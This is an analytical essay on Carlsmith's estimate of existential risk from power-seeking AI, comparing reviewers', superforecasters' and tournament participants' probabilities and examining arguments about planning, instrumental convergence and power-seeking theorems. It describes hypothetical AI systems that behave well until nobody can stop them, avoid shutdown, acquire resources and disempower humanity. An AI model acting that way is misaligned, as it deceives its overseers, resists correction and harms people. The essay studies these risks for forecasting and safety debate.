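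Garfinkel illustrated this with a toy car that can either leave its engine off or start it and choose among many speeds. All but one of its possible journeys require the engine to be on, so an objective picked at random will almost always favour starting it. Yet penalizing the car for starting its engine will soon train it to stay put. Adding finer speed settings increases the number of possible journeys but doesn't make the training harder. In this case, at least, the number of objectives that power would help achieve is a poor guide to how hard it is to train away power-seeking. Garfinkel acknowledged that this was about the simplest case imaginable and that the car didn't plan.

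He thought the same might hold for more complicated systems. If trainers consistently penalized coercion, their feedback would have to generalize extremely badly to produce a system that conquers the world. Carlsmith worried more that trainers would reward good behaviour that came from bad reasoning. A system trained to do science might come to want scientific knowledge above all, realize that it should behave well until nobody can stop it, and then pass every later test. He granted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

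Garfinkel asked whether a useful AI system that doesn't kill everyone is more like a plane that doesn't crash or a pair of trousers that doesn't explode. Crashing is a natural way for a plane to fail, but no sensible method of making trousers would make them explode. Carlsmith liked the comparison, but noticed that his own intuitions depended on the terms he used. When he thought about a system's behaviour, world conquest seemed like one of many possibilities, with no special reason to expect it. Power-seeking seemed much more like the default when he thought about a system planning for its objectives.

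Carlsmith dropped the utility function from his argument but kept objectives. In a separate exchange with Soares, he gave some credence to the possibility that it was misguided to think of AI systems as roughly rational maximizers at all. He expected such assumptions to be "sneaking in at various points" in his report. If he was right, some estimates made from the planning premise still rest partly on the older premise about utility functions.

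### Putting the reviewers' numbers into Carlsmith's calculation

Replacing Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 with Garfinkel's 15%, and leaving everything else alone, gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.019

Replacing Carlsmith's estimate for premise 3 with Garfinkel's lowers the total from 5.1% to 1.9%, a factor of 2.7. Carlsmith's total is almost 13 times Garfinkel's 0.4%, so their differences on the other premises account for a further factor of 4.8. Garfinkel's lower credence in premise 1 accounts for a factor of 2.2, and premises 4 to 6 together account for another 2.2. Factors are the right measure because the drop in percentage points depends on the order in which the estimates are changed. Changing premise 3 removes 3.2 points if done first but only 0.7 if done last.

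His doubts about planning and objectives also can't explain the whole factor of 2.7, unless they lowered his other numbers too. Some of his reasons for the 15% had little to do with either concept, such as the contrast between human evolution and the way developers train AI systems.

The philosopher David Thorstad wanted Carlsmith to explain agentic planning more clearly, to say how much strategic awareness a system needs, and to offer more positive argument for instrumental convergence. His 0.1% for premise 3 is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's figure and by itself would bring Carlsmith's total down to about 0.013%. But he also doubted that humanity would be permanently disempowered, and his 0.5% for premise 5 is 80 times lower than Carlsmith's. If he had accepted Carlsmith's figures for premises 2 and 3 and kept his other four, his total would have been:

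0.75 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.005 × 0.98 ≈ 0.00035

Even if the reviewer had agreed completely with Carlsmith about planning and alignment, the reviewer's estimate would have been 0.035%, still about 145 times lower than Carlsmith's.

Asking for more argument doesn't by itself justify giving premise 3 a probability as low as Thorstad's 0.1%. Suppose a sceptic thinks instrumental convergence has a 5% chance of being true, and would give premise 3 Carlsmith's 40% if it is. That alone makes the probability of premise 3 at least 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, which is 20 times Thorstad's figure. To reach 0.1% this way, the sceptic must be more than 99.7% sure that instrumental convergence is false. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough for the argument from power-seeking. If so, the thesis is unproven,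 but a forecaster could agree with that and still give premise 3 a probability of 10% or 20%.

Carlsmith himself later called the thesis "too-often-left-amorphous". He suggests in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic analyses relied heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, a system has to weigh its chances before trying, and the prediction is less simple.

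David Wallace, another philosopher, also doubted that alignment would be very difficult, but for a different reason. He suspected that people won't learn to build APS systems without learning a lot about AI goals and motivations, and he doubted that developers would give such systems their goals through anything as crude as training data. If so, the advance that makes premise 1 true also makes premise 3 less likely. He gave premise 3 a credence of 30%, which would lower Carlsmith's total only to 3.9%.

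Wallace's total is low because he gave premise 1 only a 10% chance. If APS systems do become feasible, his estimates imply a risk of about 17% (0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.75), more than twice the 7.9% implied by Carlsmith's. Wallace therefore thought such systems would be more dangerous than Carlsmith did, even though his total was 2% and Carlsmith's was 5%.

Reviewers who questioned the agency concepts did not consistently give lower estimates. Garfinkel and Thorstad did, but Ben Levinstein, who objected that humans aren't especially power-seeking, gave a total of 12%, and Eli Lifland, who wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, gave 30%.

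Soares thought agentic planning was a much weaker condition than Carlsmith did. He argued that any system able to design a machine for a specific job in the world must be directing its thought at consequences, which he was willing to call planning for an objective. Carlsmith wasn't sure that such planning would always generalize to seeking power. He pointed out that evolution produced squirrels that hide nuts for the winter without giving them a general ability to work out what else would help them survive it.

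Rohin Shah, who had rejected the maximizer premise in 2019, wasn't one of the twelve reviewers but worked through the six premises in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He wrote down his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then raised his estimate to about 4% because he thought he had given premise 4 too low a probability. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate to his greater optimism about possible remedies.

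Twelve reviewers are too few to establish a general correlation, and Open Philanthropy didn't choose them at random. It approached some because it expected them to disagree with the report in one direction or the other, so close agreement would have been surprising. Others came through an invitation to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, or in other ways. The organisers did not prioritise learning how mainstream machine learning researchers would react.

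### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, the two reviewers with the highest totals, both worried that Carlsmith's method had biased his estimate downward. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reproduces a survey question that lists three ways this can happen. Forecasters may not fully condition on the earlier premises. For example, when estimating premise 5, they may picture the present world instead of one where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. They may overlook a common cause that would make several premises true together. They may avoid probabilities near 100% because these feel overconfident.

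In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares feared that the number of steps in Carlsmith's argument had largely determined his estimate. He argued that someone trying to seem reasonably uncertain will assign each step a probability near 50%. At 50% each, six steps yield about 1.6% (1/2⁶) and three yield 12.5% (1/2³), whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

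Soares's standard example was Nate Silver, who had estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying the probabilities of his getting through a series of stages. Whatever carries a candidate through the early stages probably helps him in the later ones, so the later conditional probabilities should rise sharply. Soares wanted forecasters to make them so high that splitting a stage into smaller ones would not lower the total much.

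One commenter on the reviews showed how listing near-certain conditions can noticeably lower an estimate. For example, an argument about AI also assumes that no exotic physical disaster destroys the universe first. A forecaster who listed ten such conditions and gave each a 99% probability would lower the overall estimate by almost a tenth, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Carlsmith's figures do not fit this diagnosis well. By Soares's arithmetic, going from six premises to three should multiply the total by eight, but Carlsmith's total barely changed. His 20% for the last step of the shorter version is slightly below the product of the three matching premises in the longer one, which is about 25% (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). He already knew his first answer when he made the second calculation, though, so this is weaker evidence than two independent attempts would be.

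The reviewers who compared their products with a direct judgement reported that the products were lower, as Soares had feared. Soares estimated 77% from three premises, then quickly assigned 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% to the six and got 69%. Garfinkel's product was 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that the long chain of premises had biased him downwards, even if the argument needs all of them.

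Kokotajlo's numbers show the effect most clearly. His six credences multiply to about 44%:

0.77 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.436

He stated a total of 65% and said his real distribution was more pessimistic than the product of his premise estimates, for reasons related to the fallacy. With premise 1 left at 77%, the other five would have to average about 97% to give 65%, but his estimates for them average 89%. Few people can tell 89% confidence from 97%, and over five premises the difference adds 21 percentage points to the total. Some of those points may instead come from catastrophes that happen without all six premises coming true, since the stated totals didn't have to be products of the premises.

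A gap between the product of the premises' probabilities and a gut estimate doesn't show which is wrong. Garfinkel's estimate of a couple of percent could have been too high because he had never considered how many things had to happen. An argument with few premises can also require more events than it lists. For example, "Misaligned systems disempower humanity" requires that the systems try, that they succeed, and that nobody reverses the outcome.

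In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims are more conjunctive than others. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He said a good argument divides its subject where the real uncertainties are and makes any common cause a separate premise. He thought the case for AI risk has at least two parts, because the AI has to arrive and then kill everyone, and three parts seemed to him close to the minimum. He didn't believe that more than about half of the risk came from scenarios in which one of his premises was false.

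He conceded that the premises could be correlated, since several could be true at once if AI progress is fast, governments are generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. He had also been considering a higher estimate for premise 5, because worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where it fully disempowers humanity might overlap more than he had allowed. That would fit with the later rise in his overall estimate to above 10%, though he hasn't said it was the reason.

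### Should survival be the conjunction?

Carlsmith had tried to offset one bias by restating his argument in terms of things going well, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares thought this missed the problem, because catastrophe still requires several things to all go wrong. Humanity survives if any one of them goes right, so moderate probabilities push the chance of survival up. Six steps at 50% each would give a 63/64 chance of survival, or about 98%.

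Soares thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. For illustration, he supposed that humanity needs three things to survive: at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that approaches alignment seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. These weren't his own estimates, but a forecaster as cautious as Carlsmith could have chosen them.

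Carlsmith found the example helpful but disputed the word "needs", because people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If, for illustration, the chance of surviving were 40% when at least one condition fails, the total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.40, or about 54%. Most of the disagreement is then about that 40%, which Soares's three numbers don't include.

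Soares thought it low for two reasons. First, he argued that alignment only had to be too difficult to finish between the first sufficiently capable system and the first careless deployment, not extraordinarily difficult. He compared hoping that alignment would be easy to hoping that one's code has no bugs. Second, he expected people to ignore warnings. He predicted that governments still wouldn't stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, even after Covid-19, a warning about pandemics that had cost ten trillion dollars. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling but pointed to the much stronger reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

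Lifland objected that Carlsmith's six premises lead readers to picture a particular system or group of systems and ask whether it would take over. He thought this made it hard to allow for the number of people who might build one. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a system that takes over, a reader who pictured one typical developer would put the risk at 10%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An alternative is to think about win conditions, as players of strategy board games often do. A win condition is a position from which a player would be confident of winning, and for AI it would be a stable situation in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity.

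Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about the need to reach a situation where nobody deploys such systems. He resisted a wider focus on winning because it would bring in human misuse of AI, other existential risks and merely mediocre futures. Lifland replied that one can ask which situations are stable enough to prevent a catastrophe without asking whether they are close to the best possible. Premises 4 and 5, read strictly, already cover every developer because they concern the combined effects of all deployed systems. Lifland gave those two premises probabilities of 90% and 80%, compared with Carlsmith's 65% and 40%.

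## Where superforecasters and AI risk researchers part ways

Most reviewers of Carlsmith's report were philosophers or worked on AI. Open Philanthropy also wanted the views of superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, so it recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. The superforecasters filled in almost the same survey as the reviewers. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%. But they were more confident than he was that people would build planning systems and find them hard to align.

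### The Good Judgment forecasts

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters worked through the six premises individually. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters could also add their own forecasts there. After a final round of revisions in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

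| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Major damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
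| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The difference between the last two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the discussion, because new people joined and OpenAI released GPT-4 in the meantime.

In five of the 21 first-round forecasts, the total was 5% or more, and in several it was below one in a million. Expertise in AI doesn't seem to have raised the estimates. The median total was about 0.15% among the AI experts and 0.35% among the non-experts who gave a definite number.

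### Why the medians multiply to 0.2%

The six medians from May 2023 multiply to 0.2%, but the median of the forecasters' own totals was 1%. These figures can differ even if no forecaster made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. The first gives them 10% and 90%, the second gives them 90% and 10%, and the third gives both 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. If the third forecaster had given both premises 90%, the medians would have multiplied to 81%, while the median total would still have been 9%.

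In September 2022, the product of the superforecasters' medians was about three times the median total they stated. By May 2023, the product had fallen and the stated total had risen, so the product was about a fifth of the total.

Some forecasters also gave totals far from the product of their own six numbers. One AI expert's credences multiply to 0.4%, but the expert's stated total was 15%. A non-expert gave "20% or around 0%". The survey asked about such differences because of the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy. The stated 1% is therefore the right figure for comparing overall estimates. The medians for individual premises only roughly show where the forecasters disagree with Carlsmith.

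### Accepting the planners and doubting the takeover

The two sets of numbers stay close until the fifth premise. Through premise 4, the superforecasters' medians give:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 ≈ 0.104

The superforecasters' figures imply roughly a 10% chance that misaligned systems will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 13.5%. The probabilities of the last two premises multiply to 2% for the superforecasters (0.05 × 0.40) and 38% for Carlsmith (0.40 × 0.95).

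The superforecasters and Carlsmith reach similar results through premise 4 because two disagreements nearly cancel. The superforecasters' product for the first three premises is 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they thought the trillion dollars of damage much less likely to follow. If Carlsmith had used their medians for the first three premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would have doubled to 10.3%. If they had used his first three instead, their total would have fallen to 0.1%. Doubt that people will build planners, or that aligning them will be hard, therefore can't explain the superforecasters' lower estimate.

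The individual forecasts fit this reading. Carlsmith gave premises 3 and 5 a probability of 40% each. Twelve of the 20 superforecasters who answered premise 3 gave it more than that, but only two of the 21 did so for premise 5. Two forecasters were certain that alignment would be much harder. One of them was also certain that major damage would follow, gave disempowerment 20%, and ended with a total of 12%. The other gave major damage 0.001% and ended with a total of 0.000002%.

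One AI expert had trouble with the concepts behind the planning premise and answered every question twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness. Carlsmith's definition requires only "reasonable accuracy", which leaves room for different standards. The expert's two answers on incentives averaged 89%, so neither can have been below 78%. Under both definitions, the expert thought people would probably want such systems.

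A forecaster may still have expressed doubts about AI goals in the later premises. A system with short-lived objectives might do serious damage while seeking power for one task and then stop, whereas a strict maximizer would always have a reason to continue. Someone who expected systems with short-lived objectives could accept premise 2 and give premise 5 a very low probability. Someone who expected governments to shut the systems down in time could give the same numbers, so readers can't tell from the medians which of these views forecasters held.

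Nine of the September forecasters gave at least 95% to premise 6, the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and eight gave 20% or less. Six of the ten AI experts were in the low group, and seven of the eleven non-experts were in the high group. Forecasters could have given a low figure because they expected AI systems to use the future well, or because they didn't count a world with living people in it as a catastrophe. Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on this premise because he regarded it as largely a matter of ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the gap in the last two premises comes from the estimates of disempowerment itself.

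### The 6% estimate

Good Judgment also asked some questions that did not use the six premises. The superforecasters' median estimates were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's potential by 2200.

Multiplying 0.40 by 0.06 gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200. That is more than twice the 1% for power-seeking AI, but the later question allows another 130 years for a catastrophe and doesn't require the systems to be planners. The forecasters also answered it directly instead of in six steps, which critics of Carlsmith's method would expect to raise the estimate. The results don't show how much each of these differences contributed.

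The same group put the chance of affordable APS systems by 2070 at 80%, twice its figure for AGI by that date. Carlsmith noted that the two estimates can be consistent because the thresholds differ, but he wasn't sure the definitions justified so large a gap. If the superforecasters had a fairly modest system in mind for premise 1, that would help explain why they thought such systems were unlikely to overpower everyone.

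### Why Carlsmith barely moved

When the results came out in October 2023, Carlsmith's own estimate was above 10%, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. He lowered his only somewhat. The arguments in the written reviews hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to the numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people rate the risk lower than he does.

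Carlsmith accepted that, to be consistent, he should become somewhat less worried after seeing low numbers, since high numbers would have made him more worried. The size of the change depends on how likely he had thought each result. Suppose, with invented figures, that he had started at 12%, had been 75% confident that the numbers would be low, and would have gone up to 15% if they had been high. Low numbers should then take him down only to 11%, because 0.75 × 11% + 0.25 × 15% = 12%. He hadn't recorded a forecast beforehand, but he thought he would have considered low numbers more likely.

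He also saw a weakness in judging the forecasters by their arguments. Much of the disagreement may be about how much weight to give considerations that everyone already knows. Those weights are hard to argue about in writing, and choosing them may be where good forecasters have the greatest advantage. If so, a review's estimate could have some value even if its arguments are unpersuasive.

Some forecasters gave higher numbers than Good Judgment's superforecasters. Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, discussed the report with Samotsvety, a forecasting group he belonged to. He had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everyone seemed to put the chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% or more, and many put it at 10% or more. The corresponding product for the superforecasters is 0.5%. Samotsvety's estimates show that skill at forecasting doesn't by itself lead people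 to a figure near 1%. But people who choose to spend time discussing AI risk with Lifland may be unusually receptive to the arguments, so the higher estimates don't show that Good Judgment's were wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Carlsmith compared his position to that of experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

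The gap between experts and superforecasters was widest for AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The institute also asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. Both groups placed most of this risk after 2050. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 0.73%.

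These questions are only about how many people would die. If AI systems took power permanently but kept everyone alive, Carlsmith's fifth premise would be true and both tournament questions would resolve as "no". The tournament's forecasts are therefore not a direct test of his estimate, though in the tournament, too, superforecasters gave much lower figures than specialists.

Several participants doubted that the two sides had engaged properly. One replied to Carlsmith that most superforecasters hadn't gone into the arguments in any depth and that "barely any arguing happened" in his subgroup. Another, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that people anchored on the estimates by Ord and Carlsmith in the background material, perhaps because they saw these as the most pessimistic respectable view and didn't want to go higher. A sceptical participant complained of pressure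 towards higher estimates, saying that answering dozens of questions about what might cause extinction felt "a bit like a push poll".

In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, asked whether the results should make people less worried. He suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion among dozens of other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. He also compared the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction from all causes with Ord's one in six. Part of that sixteenfold gap arises because Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, not just extinction.

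*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up by the institute, examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. The result weakens the argument that superforecasters' record makes them more trustworthy than specialists, but it doesn't favour the specialists either. Most evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how much accuracy declines over eighty years.

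### The sceptics and the concerned

The institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out why the disagreement had survived. It recruited eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded this study, recommended some of the concerned group, and the institute searched more widely for the rest. It chose AI safety researchers and generalists whom it expected to put the chance above 10%.

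The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarize that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Five sceptics had raised their estimates because their views had changed, and four had lowered theirs. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them. Persuasion wasn't the main cause of even this small convergence, because three of those six attributed their lower estimates to the growing response of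 governments and the public to AI.

The study defined existential catastrophe much more narrowly than Carlsmith did. It counted only extinction, or at least a million years in which humanity's population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they now thought an AI takeover was more likely relative to such a catastrophe. On Carlsmith's question, the same change of mind could have left the estimate unchanged or raised it. But the definition doesn't explain most of the gap between the two groups. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' medians were 1% and 32%.

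Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the explanation that the groups hadn't engaged or didn't understand each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. This partly answers Alexander's complaint about the tournament. But the institute had picked the sceptics for their low estimates, so their failure to change those estimates is weak evidence of how a random group of superforecasters would respond to the same arguments.

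A second possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 candidate "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. The answer to a good crux would change an estimate a lot, and either answer is reasonably likely. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If a typical pair from opposite groups learned the answer, the gap between their estimates would be expected to narrow from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

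The institute's research director told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the sceptics gave this finding only about a 1% chance of happening. If it did happen, their estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, they would have to lower their estimate only to about 0.09% to be consistent. So the sceptics could respond quite strongly to evidence about dangerous AI and still expect to see almost none of it by 2030.

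METR's question is also the part of the study closest to the step from planning to power-seeking. It covers abilities that instrumental convergence predicts would be useful to a system, though a system could have all of them without an objective that leads it to use them. Questions about demonstrations of harmful power-seeking were among the most informative for the sceptics. They generally didn't find theoretical arguments for AI risk persuasive, but said they would respond to real demonstrations that confirmed those arguments. Replacing maximizers with planners means the theoretical argument assumes less, but it gives these sceptics no new demonstrations to observe.

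Goals do appear among the four main sources of disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues identify. The groups differed over:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond human abilities in all relevant areas;
- how commonly AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced system;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

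The disagreement about goals is over what goals AI systems will have and how often dangerous ones will arise. A sceptic could think dangerous goals are rare in both planners and maximizers. The other three disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same account of AI goals. The study doesn't estimate how much each disagreement contributes to the gap.

The researchers also found that the two groups' outlooks differed beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. They were also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps.

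### How the deadline affects the gap

Expectations about the longer term explained much more of the disagreement than expectations about 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with the sceptics putting the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. Some sceptics added that AI might still need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks might continue to require people.

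The researchers then asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and very low human well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the concerned group gave 40%. Some of these outcomes could come from accidents or misuse, so the figures cover more than the risk from misaligned goals.

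| Group | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 1% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI exists by 2070 | By 2200 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
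| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | At least one of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI | Next 1,000 years | 30% |
| Concerned participants, 2023 | At least one of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI | Next 1,000 years | 40% |

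Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This displacement is close to what Carlsmith's fifth premise describes, though not everyone would regard it as a bad outcome. Anyone who expects it around 2450 should give the premise a low probability by 2070, even if they are sure that AI systems will eventually seek power and get it.

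## Whether a weaker premise should lower the estimate

A forecaster who switches from writing about utility maximizers to writing about planners may only have restated her argument, which gives her no reason to change her credence in catastrophe. She might have a reason if she has lost confidence that advanced AI systems will be maximizers, or if she has learned something about planners, such as how often they seek power.

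### An example with three kinds of system

Suppose she sorts possible futures by what the most capable AI systems turn out to be. They could be strict maximizers with stable goals for the whole world, planners of other kinds, or systems that don't plan. She puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 50% with maximizers, 20% with other planners and 2% with non-planners. At first she gives maximizers an 80% chance and the other two 10% each, so her total is:

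0.80 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.422

Restating the argument changes none of these numbers, but it can change the figure she publishes. If she used to report the chance that a maximizer causes a catastrophe, her figure was 40% (0.80 × 0.50). The chance that a planner of any kind causes one is 42%. This can't be lower than the first figure, because strict maximizers count as planners here. But the chance of catastrophe if the premise is true can fall. It is 50% if the systems are maximizers and about 47% (0.42 / 0.90) if they are planners of any kind. A reader who saw her replace 50% with 47% might think she had become more optimistic, even though her total estimate hadn't changed.

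Now suppose the critics of coherence arguments persuade her, and she moves most of her confidence from maximizers to other planners:

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.242

She has moved 60 percentage points of probability from maximizers, which carry a 50% risk, to other planners, which carry a 20% risk, so the total falls by 18 points. If she had thought other planners were just as dangerous as maximizers, the total would have been 45.2% both before and after. The table shows these cases and two in which she learns something about planners. The risks for maximizers and non-planners stay at 50% and 2%.

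| Case | Maximizers | Other planners | Non-planners | Risk with other planners | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view, however she words it | 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 42.2% |
| Less confidence in maximizers | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 24.2% |
| Less confidence in maximizers, but planners equally dangerous | 20% | 70% | 10% | 50% | 45.2% |
| Less confidence in maximizers, then worrying evidence about planners | 20% | 70% | 10% | 30% | 31.2% |
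| Less confidence in maximizers, then certainty that developers will build planners | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 26.0% |

Whether the weaker premise should lower her estimate therefore depends on the risk she assigns to planners that aren't maximizers, which is an average over very different systems. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes agents as varying in degree of rationality and in the complexity of their representations. Her 70% for other planners might consist of 20% for near-maximizers, with a 45% risk, and 50% for much more limited planners, with a 10% risk. The average risk would still be 20%. Two people who argue about "planners" may be thinking of different ends of this range.

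### What maximizing adds to planning

A strict maximizer always has something to gain from more resources, as a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares illustrates. In the model, which Thorstad examines in his 2024 paper, a superintelligent agent moves resources around a universe divided into regions, scores each region, and tries to maximize the sum of the scores over time. If it doesn't care what happens in the region where people live, it will strip that region of resources whenever they are useful elsewhere. Caring a little doesn't protect people either. If the best and worst states of their region differ by 10 points on the agent's scale, and taking the region's resources would raise the agent's total by more than 10 points, every optimal strategy takes them.

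Thorstad answers that the scores presumably come from the designers, who could give the human region a high one. The same agent would then move resources towards people. He also suggests capping the agent's utility, making the agent risk-averse, or having it ignore any act that people would probably judge catastrophic. Soares could reply that nobody knows how to build these safeguards reliably, but the model doesn't show that they are difficult to build.

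The model gives the forecaster a reason to estimate a lower risk from planners than from maximizers. A planner whose objective is to deliver a parcel by noon gains little from controlling the rest of the world, and after noon it gains nothing from doing so. Carlsmith's definition covers such planners, but it also covers planners with open-ended objectives, such as earning as much as possible for a company. These could treat resources much as the model's agent does, even if their preferences were incomplete in other respects.

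### Theorems about power

The best-known attempt to prove that AI systems will seek power is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They measure an agent's power in a state by how well it can expect to do from then on when it is uncertain what the agent will find rewarding. If one state offers every kind of future that another does, and more, then it gives the agent at least as much power under most ways of reshuffling the rewards among outcomes. Moving towards such states also tends to be the best policy. An agent that has been switched off has only one future, so staying on is better under most reshufflings.

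In a simplified version, an agent can settle in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. If each state is randomly assigned a different reward, being switched off has the highest reward in one case out of four. In the other three, an agent that follows its best policy avoids being switched off.

Thorstad replies by making the off state bigger. Suppose the designers replace it with a sealed "Dreamland" of 97 rooms, where the agent does nothing but count sheep, and leave the other three places unchanged. If rewards are assigned at random, the highest now falls in Dreamland 97 times out of 100. If such counts predict behaviour, developers could make AI systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland. One might answer that any sophisticated agent would notice that the 97 rooms are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for this answer, but giving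 it means no longer predicting behaviour by counting states.

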